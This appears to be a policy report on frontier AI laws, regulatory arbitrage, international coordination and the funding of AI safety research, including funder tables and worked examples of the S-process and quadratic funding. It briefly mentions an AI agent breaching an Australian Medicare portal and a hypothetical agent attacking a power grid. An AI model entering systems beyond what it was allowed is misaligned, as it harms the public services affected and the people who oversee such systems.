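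The more common problem in the frontier laws is duplication. California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. From 2027, a developer that has a serious incident may have to report it to four offices in three states: one in California, one in New York, and two in Illinois (an emergency agency and the attorney general). All three laws have a clause that could let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard instead, but none of these clauses lets a developer substitute a report made to another state.

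Duplicate reporting costs money but does little harm to safety if the forms are similar. It may even help, since a company that must report to New York within 72 hours has little reason to take the 15 days California allows. Schruers's group estimates that replacing state AI laws with one federal standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue based on the assumption that AI would spread faster, so the figure is a poor measure of the cost of filing the same safety report twice. The burden would be greatest for small companies, but few of them train models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

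**Weak enforcement across borders** can make even a well-written rule ineffective. Australia's committee wanted to hear from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but he declined and sent Kwon. A country can block a foreign company's service or fine its local branch, but both are difficult if the company has no local assets and many citizens use its products. Both would be even harder against an anonymous network. The size of the penalty also matters. The week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of past incidents, so two days of that review cost as much as California's maximum fine for one violation.

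### Do developers move to laxer places?

Businesses engage in regulatory arbitrage when they arrange their affairs to fall under weaker rules. If AI developers could easily do this, the government with the weakest rules could set the standard for everyone.

The evidence so far is weak, but it mostly suggests that frontier AI laws do not cause developers to leave in large numbers. California's law has applied since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. Their staying is only weak evidence because large developers were already publishing much of what the law requires. Leaving would also achieve little if New York and the EU continued to apply their rules to companies that serve people there.

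Companies have other ways to avoid a strict rule that don't require moving their engineers. They can withhold a product, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a model that handles images out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. They can also go to court, as xAI did in Colorado, or lobby for a weaker law. New York's RAISE Act first passed with maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final version cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

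Advanced processors provide much better evidence of arbitrage. The United States restricts their sale to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same processors in data centres in other countries. Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department issued a rule to address this loophole on 16 November 2026. A week later, the department restricted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

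Incentives probably explain the difference. Export controls deny developers processors that they badly need and can easily rent abroad. A disclosure law only requires documents, and avoiding it by moving a laboratory would mean persuading hundreds of specialists to emigrate. More developers might leave if a state banned a profitable kind of model.

Token networks could move more easily than companies. Their processors are already in many countries, and a foundation with a few employees can register wherever the rules suit it. Rules based on where people use a model would still apply, but a regulator would have to find someone to enforce them against.

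### The case for many rulebooks

Nobody yet knows which safety rules work, and separate laws let governments try several at once. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy". He accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes a three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

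The three frontier laws give some support to this view. Governor Gavin Newsom presented California's law as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York adopted California's definitions but shortened the reporting deadline. Illinois then added outside audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Obernolte and Trahan's federal draft used the same revenue limit and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, and also required audits. The states have therefore helped to shape a national rule that is still a draft.

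Different state rules can show what works only if somebody compares the results. California's first public summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, New York's until 2028 and Illinois's until 2029. The California and New York summaries will combine incidents and leave out company names, and the Illinois bill provides for the same. Outsiders may therefore struggle to tell whether a 72-hour reporting deadline led to better reports than a 15-day one.

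Different places also have different needs. Australia may care most about intrusions into public services, and Utah about children's use of chatbots. With separate rules, one jurisdiction can also catch what another misses. If 10²⁶ FLOP turns out to be too high a threshold, the EU will already have been examining models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. A single global threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed those models everywhere.

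Strict rules in a large market can affect the models offered in countries that haven't copied the law. A developer that has to test a model for the EU will probably offer the same tested model in Brazil, because maintaining two versions is expensive. This effect is stronger for testing rules than for reporting rules. OpenAI could have used the same safeguards worldwide and still had no duty to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

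Differing national and state rules work best when each government covers a different part of the problem or adds to a shared minimum. They work badly when a danger starts in one country and causes harm in another, because each government can reasonably assume that another will deal with it.

### What coordination exists

A network of government AI safety institutes has existed since November 2024. Its founding members included the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Australia. Members have tested models together and compared their methods, which helps prevent two institutes from reaching different conclusions about the same model for trivial reasons. The network cannot order a company to do anything, and the institutes have different powers at home. It also did not provide a quick warning in the Medicare case, since Australia's institute learned of the breach nine days after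 OpenAI's email. A standing agreement among members to share incident reports would be a modest but useful addition.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI has more legal force because it binds the countries that ratify it once it takes effect. It opened for signature in September 2024 and requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI. However, each country may choose how to meet these aims for private companies. The convention exempts national security and, in most cases, research on systems that are not yet available for use. It also sets no deadline for reporting incidents. So an unreleased agent that enters a foreign government's portal during a test would be a difficult case even between two countries that had ratified the convention.

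The newest arrangement is between the United States and China. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could matter a great deal if an AI agent attacked a power grid and each government had to decide quickly whether the other had ordered the attack. But it connects only two governments, and neither has announced a requirement for companies to report incidents to them.

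## Who pays for AI safety research?

Charities, governments and AI companies all pay for AI safety research. The largest charitable funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It gave nearly three-quarters of the grant money that the main charitable funders reported for that year. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

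### The main charitable funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, including Manifund itself, a website where people propose projects in public and donors choose which to support. The table shows the eight funders with a sum above zero for 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation, which may soon be one of the largest.

| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the sums count |
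|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $409M | $1B | Published grants from two funds; for 2026, planned giving on catastrophic risks |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | $60M | $200M | Gifts it directed; for 2026, a target it has since taken down |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35M | $64M | Recommended grants, mostly for AI |
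| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | Its own funds | $30M | $100M | Manifund's figure for AI safety; for 2026, the most it plans to give in all its areas |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | About $15M | $40M | Manifund's estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | Research grants; for 2026, an estimate |
| Manifund | Donors on its website | $6M | $8M | Donations to projects; for 2026, ten months scaled up to a year |
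| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | Donors to the charity EA Funds | $1.2M | $4M | Recorded grants; for 2026, mainly what the old fund had left |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate for "AI resilience" |

The 2025 sums are similar enough to add because nearly all of them count grants that a funder made or recommended during the year. They total about $566 million, and Coefficient's share is 72%. Some money may be counted twice because these funders also give to one another. The Astralis Foundation is also on Manifund's list but has no separate 2025 figure. It gave a little over $30 million in its first 18 months. If it gave $30 million of that in 2025, Coefficient's share would still be 69%.

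Economists sometimes measure concentration by squaring each share of the total, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the result. Ten funders giving equal amounts would score 10. The eight that gave money in 2025 score about 1.8, so funding was more concentrated than if two funders had each given half.

The 2026 column mixes plans, targets and estimates, so a total would mean little. Still, the gap between Coefficient and the next-largest funder appears to be narrowing, as Coefficient gave nearly seven times as much as that funder in 2025 and expects to give about four times as much as the next-largest in 2026.

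### What counts as safety funding

Longterm Wiki (2026) cites a count of Open Philanthropy's recorded grants for 2024, which found only $28 million for technical safety research, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for the same year, but this total also includes security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and supporting new organisations). A figure closer to $28 million is better for estimating how many experiments the money bought.

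There are three defensible totals for Coefficient in 2025:

- $324 million in published grants from its main AI fund
- $351 million in commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, by its own account
- $409 million in published grants if a second fund, for other work on global catastrophic risks, is included.

The $351 million seems to cover a narrower category than the main fund, which also pays for policy work, yet it exceeds the fund's published total. This is probably because Coefficient doesn't publish every grant. Manifund found that the public list leaves out Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

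A commitment may also cover several years. Coefficient says it is on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, including $352 million in August, as much as in all of 2025. But the total includes more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a gift of $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. This is almost exactly a third of $68 million, so it is probably the first year's payment. The grantees will therefore spend much of the 2026 money in 2027 or later.

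Pledges can be even vaguer. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years, which is between about €7 million and €17 million a year. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund reports that this funding seems not to have materialised and that the fund's website no longer mentions it.

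### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, held about $140 billion in the company's shares and $27 billion in rights to more at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. Nearly all of this went to 208 community organisations in the United States, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). Manifund therefore counts the foundation's safety funding for 2025 as zero.

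In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, according to Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026). OpenAI listed four areas for the money: life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026) reports that by early December the foundation had approved the full $1 billion and paid out several hundred million.

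Only part of that is for safety, and the share is unclear. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but it had not listed them publicly by 1 November. "Resilience" covers defence against biological threats and cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. An equal split among these four areas would give model safety about $33 million, slightly less than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. By comparison, the foundation is spending more than $125 million on health data alone (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*).

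The foundation also has a conflict of interest, because research showing that OpenAI should delay a product could reduce the value of the foundation's own assets. This is a reason to want other funders too, though it doesn't make the research it funds wrong. When Coefficient invests in AI companies, it donates its shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid profiting from the policies it supports. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

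### Governments and companies

Public and private money are often mixed. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The backers don't publish how much each gave, so the £27 million can't be used as a figure for British government spending, and adding it to Schmidt Sciences' total could count some money twice.

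In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run a programme called AI Forge. It offers universities about $1.5 million per project for a year of work on subjects such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

The leading AI companies' joint funding has been small. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with over $10 million. The fund had distributed most of its money by the end of 2025 and announced no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026. Manifund thinks the fund is winding down. Coefficient committed about 35 times the fund's original sum in August 2026 alone.

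Individual companies have made larger offers. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. This could be very useful to a university team that can't afford to test large models, but the team would still need money for salaries. Nvidia makes the processors, so the computing power probably costs it less than $250 million.

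Developers' own safety teams may well receive more than all of these schemes. Their budgets are hard to isolate because the same work can make a model both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic, for example, moved about 100 employees to safety and security in November 2026. If each costs $1 million a year in pay and computing (an assumption, not a reported figure), that transfer alone is worth about $100 million a year.

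Researchers at AI companies have access to unreleased models that outsiders rarely get. But their employers choose what they study and publish, so company funding can't simply replace grants to independent researchers.

### Few sources, many decisions

Five of the funders have published figures for both money and grants in 2025:

| Funder | Grants | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 232 | $1.8 million |
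| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 88 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 27 | $370,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 20 | $58,000 |
| Manifund | 144 | $41,000 |

Coefficient supplied 89% of these five funders' money but made only 45% of the grants. Small grants matter beyond their dollar value because new organisations often start with them. EA Funds (2026) makes this argument for its Transformative AI Fund, and Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives an example. In August 2023, four people used Manifund budgets to give $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group that later merged into Resolution, which received the $160 million grant. Manifund chose this success story while raising money, so the example doesn't show how often small grants work.

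The large funders also divide decisions among individuals. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about 40 people approve quick grants, each from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,000. A researcher turned down by one of these people can often ask another.

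The sources of the money are much less varied. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. He and Tallinn also support Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which a panel of evaluators advises several donors. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million. A list of a dozen funders can therefore overstate how many people would have to stop giving before the money ran out.

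Funders also share some of their evaluators and advisers. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025) and are now evaluators for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences. This overlap is understandable because experienced evaluators are scarce, but it makes the funders' decisions less independent than they look.

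The concentration of funding is clearest in the recipients' own accounts. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. Yet Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* records a single three-year grant of $28.7 million from Coefficient in September 2025, which could be as much as 96% of the total. Epoch AI lists $26.1 million from Coefficient in 2026 and about $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

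Many people can approve funding for an AI safety project, but a large part of the field depends on money from one couple.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other long-term causes. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

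The fund had also given budgets to about 100 outsiders, who chose many of the grants themselves. This may have helped it find better projects, but it did not protect grantees when FTX ran out of money in November. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Some grantees lost promised funding they had already planned to spend. Others worried that they might have to return money they had received, because a bankrupt company's administrators can sometimes reclaim recent payments. Effective Ventures, a charity that ran several projects in the field, later agreed to return about $27 million.

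Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for support, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered fast grants. This support depended on another large funder having money available. But Open Philanthropy also became more selective, because it now had to cover more of the field with a portfolio that had fallen in value.

The field would be harder to rescue if it lost Coefficient. The other funders in the first table gave about $157 million in 2025, and would have had to more than triple their giving to replace Coefficient's. Nothing suggests that Coefficient's money is at risk in the way FTX's was, and it is trying to broaden its support. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, across all causes. Even without any fraud, though, the field could suffer serious damage if Coefficient's main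 donors changed their minds.

Like the Future Fund, the OpenAI Foundation depends on one company for almost all its wealth, but it has a much larger reserve. Grants of $1 billion a year are 0.6% of its assets, and if those assets lost 90% of their value, it would still have nearly $17 billion, provided it could sell the shares.

### Crypto donors and token networks

One of the largest gifts to an organisation working on AI risk was made in cryptocurrency. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the Future of Life Institute Shiba Inu tokens that the institute valued at about $665 million. That is more than all the funders in the first table together gave in 2025. The institute could not necessarily spend that much, since selling so many tokens pushes down their price.

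The institute lists eight grants for 2025, totalling $7.08 million, or about 1% of the gift's recorded value. It also runs its own campaigns and research, so the list understates its spending on AI risk. It is not accepting applications in autumn 2026 for its doctoral fellowships named after Buterin while it reassesses them.

A token network could pay for safety research without a donor. On Bittensor, all of a subnet's new tokens usually go to its owner, miners, validators and stakers. Money for safety work would have to come out of one of those shares, unless the work was the subnet's own task. For example, a subnet could pay miners to find dangerous flaws in AI models, as long as enough traders bought its token.

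The network could also change its rules to set some tokens aside. One per cent of the new TAO would be 36 a day, or about 13,000 a year. At an assumed price of $250 each, a year's tokens would be worth $3.3 million, nearly three times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave in 2025. But the fund would lose value whenever people lost confidence in the network. TAO's price fell sharply when Covenant AI left, and independent research on the network might be most useful during a dispute like that. Converting the tokens into ordinary money as they arrived would protect what the fund had already received, but not its future income.

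## What goes wrong when safety funders act separately?

Dozens of people decide where AI safety money goes, often without knowing what the others are planning. A good project can get two funders or none, a bad one gets several chances to find a funder, and applicants may have to explain the same idea many times. These problems are easier to show in worked examples than to measure, because funders publish the grants they make but rarely the proposals they leave to other funders.

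### Waiting for the other funder

Suppose funders A and B have $100,000 each. Both most want to fund a project that tests models for deception. It costs $100,000, and each funder values it at 10. Each also has a second choice at the same price, which it values at 6 and the other funder doesn't value at all.

| What the funders do | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay for the shared favourite | 10 | 10 |
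| A pays for it, B funds its second choice | 10 | 16 |
| B pays for it, A funds its second choice | 16 | 10 |
| Each leaves it to the other | 6 | 6 |

Each funder does best if the other pays for their shared favourite. If they can't talk, one stable outcome is for each to pay with a probability of 40%, because waiting is then worth 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 6 = 10, the same as paying. The favourite then gets nothing 36% of the time and double what it needs 16% of the time. If the funders instead split its cost and put the rest of their money into their second choices, each would get 13, assuming that half the money buys half the benefit.

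*Donor coordination* quotes a 2014 description of this problem by the charity evaluator GiveWell, in which two donors each have a reason to hide their plans and wait. EA Forum's *Philanthropic coordination* adds that both donors might instead give to their second choices immediately, each trusting the other to fund their shared favourite. GiveWell was concerned enough to limit its updates on how much charities had received. But GiveWell mostly deals with global health, and for AI safety there seems to be only anecdotal evidence, because funders don't publish which grants they withheld in the expectation that someone else would pay.

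A large donor can reduce the waiting by promising a fixed share of what a charity needs. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), the economist S. Nageeb Ali thought this a defensible solution because the large donor moves first and the others know how much is left for them. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) shows that small donors' gifts can still partly displace the large donor's later ones. If the large donor covers half of every year's shortfall and unmet needs carry over, an extra $10,000 from small donors this year reduces next year's shortfall by $10,000 and the large donor's next gift by $5,000.

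Conditional gifts also discourage waiting. Manifund reports that Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, the scheme shared by several donors, on condition that others gave $10 million. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $9.7 million of its $34.3 million as matching pledges, which recipients can collect only if they raise money elsewhere. These pledges work only if the outside donors would not have given otherwise.

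### Paying twice while another need goes unmet

Two funders who favour the same organisation may both fund it. In 2023 Tallinn was the largest donor to two simultaneous grant rounds, one at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one at Lightspeed Grants, which had similar applicants but different evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) waited for Lightspeed's decisions before settling its own, to avoid accidentally giving anyone too much. Both rounds recommended grants to FAR.AI (about $473,000 from Lightspeed and $404,000 from the fund) and Palisade Research (about $402,000 and $164,000).

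The fund's accounts give a rough measure of overpayment, because individuals can make early grants before its evaluators finish their work, and some of these grants turn out to be larger than the evaluators would have recommended. The excess was $2.5 million in 2023, or 12% of the money distributed in connection with the round, though a single $1 million gift from Tallinn to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology accounted for almost a third of it. The excess fell to 4% in 2024 and under 2% in 2025. It was not necessarily waste, since the evaluators may have been wrong and the early grants right. These figures cover only one fund, and nobody seems to have made the same calculation for the whole field.

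The evidence of unmet needs is somewhat better. Coefficient Giving says it can usually point outside donors to AI safety projects that are two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal projects its main donor, Good Ventures, funds. One reason it gives is that Good Ventures is poorly placed to support some kinds of work. Coefficient is trying to attract donors, so it has an interest in a high figure. If the figure is about right, though, better communication would solve only part of the problem, since the largest funder already knows about these projects and leaves them to others.

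### One enthusiastic funder

The unilateralist's curse applies to grants as well as to model releases, because a project needs only one funder to say yes. Suppose that each funder rejects 40% of good projects and accepts 5% of harmful ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| | One funder | Any one of three funders |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects that get no money | 40% | 6% |
| Harmful projects that get money | 5% | 14% |

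If good and harmful applications are equally common, three funders do better than one unless a harmful project does more than 3.6 times as much damage as a good one does good. Most weak safety research only wastes money, which favours having several funders. The case for several funders is weaker for projects that might teach developers how to build dangerous systems sooner.

Funders benefit greatly from knowing who has already rejected an application. Suppose half of all applications are good, and one of three funders likes a particular project. If that funder is the first to look, the project is 92% likely to be good. If the other two have already rejected it, the probability falls to 68%. The funder may still be right to pay for it, but should check more carefully. The reasons for the rejections also matter, because a refusal from a funder that avoids all lobbying is no evidence about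 the quality of a lobbying project.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes data on how often its evaluators disagree. In 2025 they worked in three tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, Main recommended $46,000, Freedom recommended $1,561,000 and Fairness recommended nothing. Of the fund's 88 grants, 33 had support from only one track. This count overstates the disagreement, because an evaluator has less reason to support a project that someone else has already paid for.

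Outright objections are much rarer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets evaluators publicly dissociate themselves from a grant and marks the grant with an asterisk for each one who does, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). There were no asterisks in 2023. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute's $119,000 grant had two, and in 2025 two grants had three between them. Those two grants totalled $697,000, about 2% of the round. None of this shows that a grant did harm, and there doesn't seem to be a public record of AI safety grants that did.

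### Applying many times

In 2026 a new scheme, grantmaking.ai, offered $1 million for AI safety projects. According to Manifund, it received 581 applications and funded 33. Published figures on how long applications take are hard to find, but if each took ten hours, applicants spent a total of about three years of full-time work, nearly all of it on proposals that weren't funded. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

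Shorter forms can save applicants a lot of time. BlueDot Impact's application for grants of up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, all 581 applicants would have spent a total of 145 hours. Decision times also vary. BlueDot takes five days on average, while Coefficient promises decisions on some programmes within three months, and the Transformative AI Fund aims for six to eight weeks but warns of delays. Someone whose savings will last two months can't apply to the slower funders one after another, so they have to prepare several applications at once.

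### Reasons to keep funders separate

Merging all the funders would end most of these problems but create others. Lewars (2026) argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that new donors should build up rivals to Coefficient instead of enlarging it. He says he has been in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. People who choose research to please a funder will tend to share its blind spots, and experts in separate organisations are more likely to notice one another's. He also thinks one organisation is unlikely to be good at judging both $100,000 and $100 million grants, because they need different amounts of checking.

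Lewars advises wealthy donors for a living and manages a fund, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. He concedes that new funders would be less experienced at first, might poach staff from existing ones, and would add little variety if they all hired people with the same views. He responds to the unilateralist's curse by saying he is proposing fewer than fifteen large funders who compare notes, not hundreds. That is a fair reply, but fifteen is still enough for the curse to matter. With the 5% error rate above, at least one of fifteen independent funders would back a harmful project 54% of the time.

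Separate funders can also keep a field funded when one of them fails, as some did after FTX collapsed. But small, independent funders are often the least secure. *A qualitative case for LTFF* argued that the field needed something like the Long-Term Future Fund to support unconventional projects and people outside major institutions. The fund closed in August 2026, and its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy, which were some of the grants that made it useful.

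### Sharing applications

The simplest remedy is to let several funders read the same application. Lightcone Commons imports proposals from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund, so those applicants don't have to start again. The organisers of grantmaking.ai also want to build a public list of what every project needs, with references and endorsements, according to *Find funding fast*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* shows what the fund would recommend with a larger budget, so other donors can see which projects nearly received more.

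Under the rules in *Lightcone Commons*, donors who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one donor is giving away $10 million and another $5 million, and both want to fund a $300,000 project, they pay $200,000 and $100,000. Neither has to guess what the other will do. The scheme adds a 5% fee, less for large donors, so the fees on a $45 million round could reach $2.25 million. That is a lot of money, but it also pays for the evaluators.

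Shared applications make it easier for evaluators to copy a colleague's opinion. They also give applicants one panel to impress instead of several. An evaluator who has served in four of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds warned in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the new scheme will have to match the fund's unusual success at getting everyone to agree not to game the system and at shutting out people who try.

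### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process (the S stands for "simulation") to combine many people's judgements. Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it. Each evaluator states how valuable the first dollar for a project would be and how quickly that value falls as the project receives more. A program then simulates the evaluators taking turns to allocate money, each time to the project they value most at that point.

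In the following example, two evaluators, Ann and Ben, allocate $60,000 in steps of $10,000. The table shows the value each puts on a project's first, second and third $10,000.

| | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10, 6, 2 | 8, 5, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 9, 5, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 4, 1 |

1. Ann gives $10,000 to X, which she values at 10.
2. Ben now values more money for X at 5, so he gives $10,000 to Z, at 7.
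3. Ann gives $10,000 to Y, at 8.
4. Ben gives X its second $10,000, at 5.
5. Ann gives Y its second $10,000, at 5.
6. Ben gives Z its second $10,000, at 4.

Every project ends up with $20,000. If Ann and Ben had each spent $30,000 without seeing the other's choices, each would have given $20,000 to X. X would have received $40,000, far more than either thought it could use well, and Y and Z would have received only $10,000 each.

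In the real process, donors state how much they value each evaluator's judgement, and this value also falls as the evaluator allocates more. The evaluators vote on which disagreements to discuss first, and after the discussion they revise their numbers and rerun the simulation. The donors can adjust the result and have the final say.

The process deliberately favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. Ben puts no value on Y, but Y still receives as much as X. This gives unusual ideas a chance, but it also means a project can be funded because one evaluator misjudged it. Since 2024 the fund has therefore included a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's values. It accounted for $10.4 million of the $63.1 million recommended in the main 2026 round.

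Funders also still have some incentive to leave projects for others to pay for. Suppose Ann expects Ben to pay for X and falsely reports that she puts no value on it. All of her money then goes to Y, which gets $30,000, while Ben still brings X up to $20,000 and has only $10,000 left for Z. By her true values, Ann's total rises from 29 to 31, while Ben's falls from 25 to 21. The discussions make this kind of false report harder to get away with, but funders still have to rely partly on trusting each other to be honest.

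The 2026 round had other problems. The Freedom track's recommendations came to $31.2 million, though the organisers had expected $2 million to $4 million. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the process, admitted to confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and said that some projects the evaluators had recommended did not go forward. The organisers had asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. They now say that the panel has no power to decide and that they were wrong to say it could veto grants. At least three of its members, including FAR.AI, were themselves recommended for money in 2025, which makes it awkward for them to advise on other applicants.

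### Regranting

In regranting, a donor gives other people budgets to spend as they see fit. Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, argues that a very large donor whose last dollars do little good should pass money to people and smaller institutions whose judgement it respects. Regranters can act quickly and may know applicants whom a large foundation would never meet. But they can also duplicate one another's grants unless they tell each other what they are funding.

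The Survival and Flourishing Fund rewards its regranters, whom it calls Speculators, according to how their choices look later. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* gives the example of Alice, who has a budget of $200,000:

1. Alice recommends an early grant of $50,000, which leaves her with $150,000 to allocate.
2. Evaluators in the next main round judge the project. If they recommend $120,000 in total, it receives another $70,000. If they recommend only $30,000, it keeps the original $50,000.
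3. The evaluators also judge how good Alice's grant was, compared with the best dollar in the round. Suppose they consider her $50,000 as useful as $33,000 spent that well.
4. Tallinn decides how much to add to all the Speculators' budgets together. If this comes to three times the value of their grants, Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her new budget is $249,000.

If the evaluators had valued Alice's grant at only $5,000, she would have received $15,000 and ended with $165,000. (If Alice is an evaluator, the program excludes her own opinions.) Good judges therefore gain influence over time. But the surest way to gain influence is to predict what the next panel will like, which weakens one of the main reasons for having independent regranters.

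Early grants are also hard to reverse. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommendation because of a researcher's public statements, but an early grant to him had already been paid.

### Pooled funds and payment afterwards

In a pooled fund, donors put their money together and one team decides how to spend it. Applicants fill in one form, and donors don't fund the same work twice. The AI Safety Fund, for example, received money from four AI developers and from philanthropic donors including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. But an applicant whom the team turns down loses access to all the fund's donors. A pooled fund also depends on its administrator. The Meridian Institute, which first ran the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum had to take over the fund.

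Retroactive funding pays for work that has already succeeded, which is easier to judge than a proposal. By the end of September 2026, the Corrigibility Research Fund had paid $75,000 in prizes for existing research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which AI companies check one another's security under independent supervision. In early 2024, the token network Optimism retroactively gave 30 million of its tokens to about 500 projects after a vote by selected members.

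Somebody still has to pay for the work upfront. Suppose a project costs $50,000, has a 30% chance of success, and would win a $200,000 prize. An investor who paid the costs in return for the prize could expect $60,000 on average and might agree. If the investor thought the donor was only 80% likely to pay, the expected payment would fall to $48,000, and the project would probably not start. Investors also have little reason to worry about a project that could do serious harm, because they can't lose more than their $50,000. A prize could exclude risky methods, but the donor would have to anticipate them.

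### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding is a popular method among DAOs and other blockchain projects. Many people make small gifts, and a matching pool adds money according to a formula that favours projects with many supporters. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, set a project's ideal total as the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

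F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots of their donations sum to 100, and the ideal total is 100 squared, or $10,000. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the ideal total is $100. Donors gave $100 in both cases, but the pool adds $9,900 to the first project and nothing to the second.

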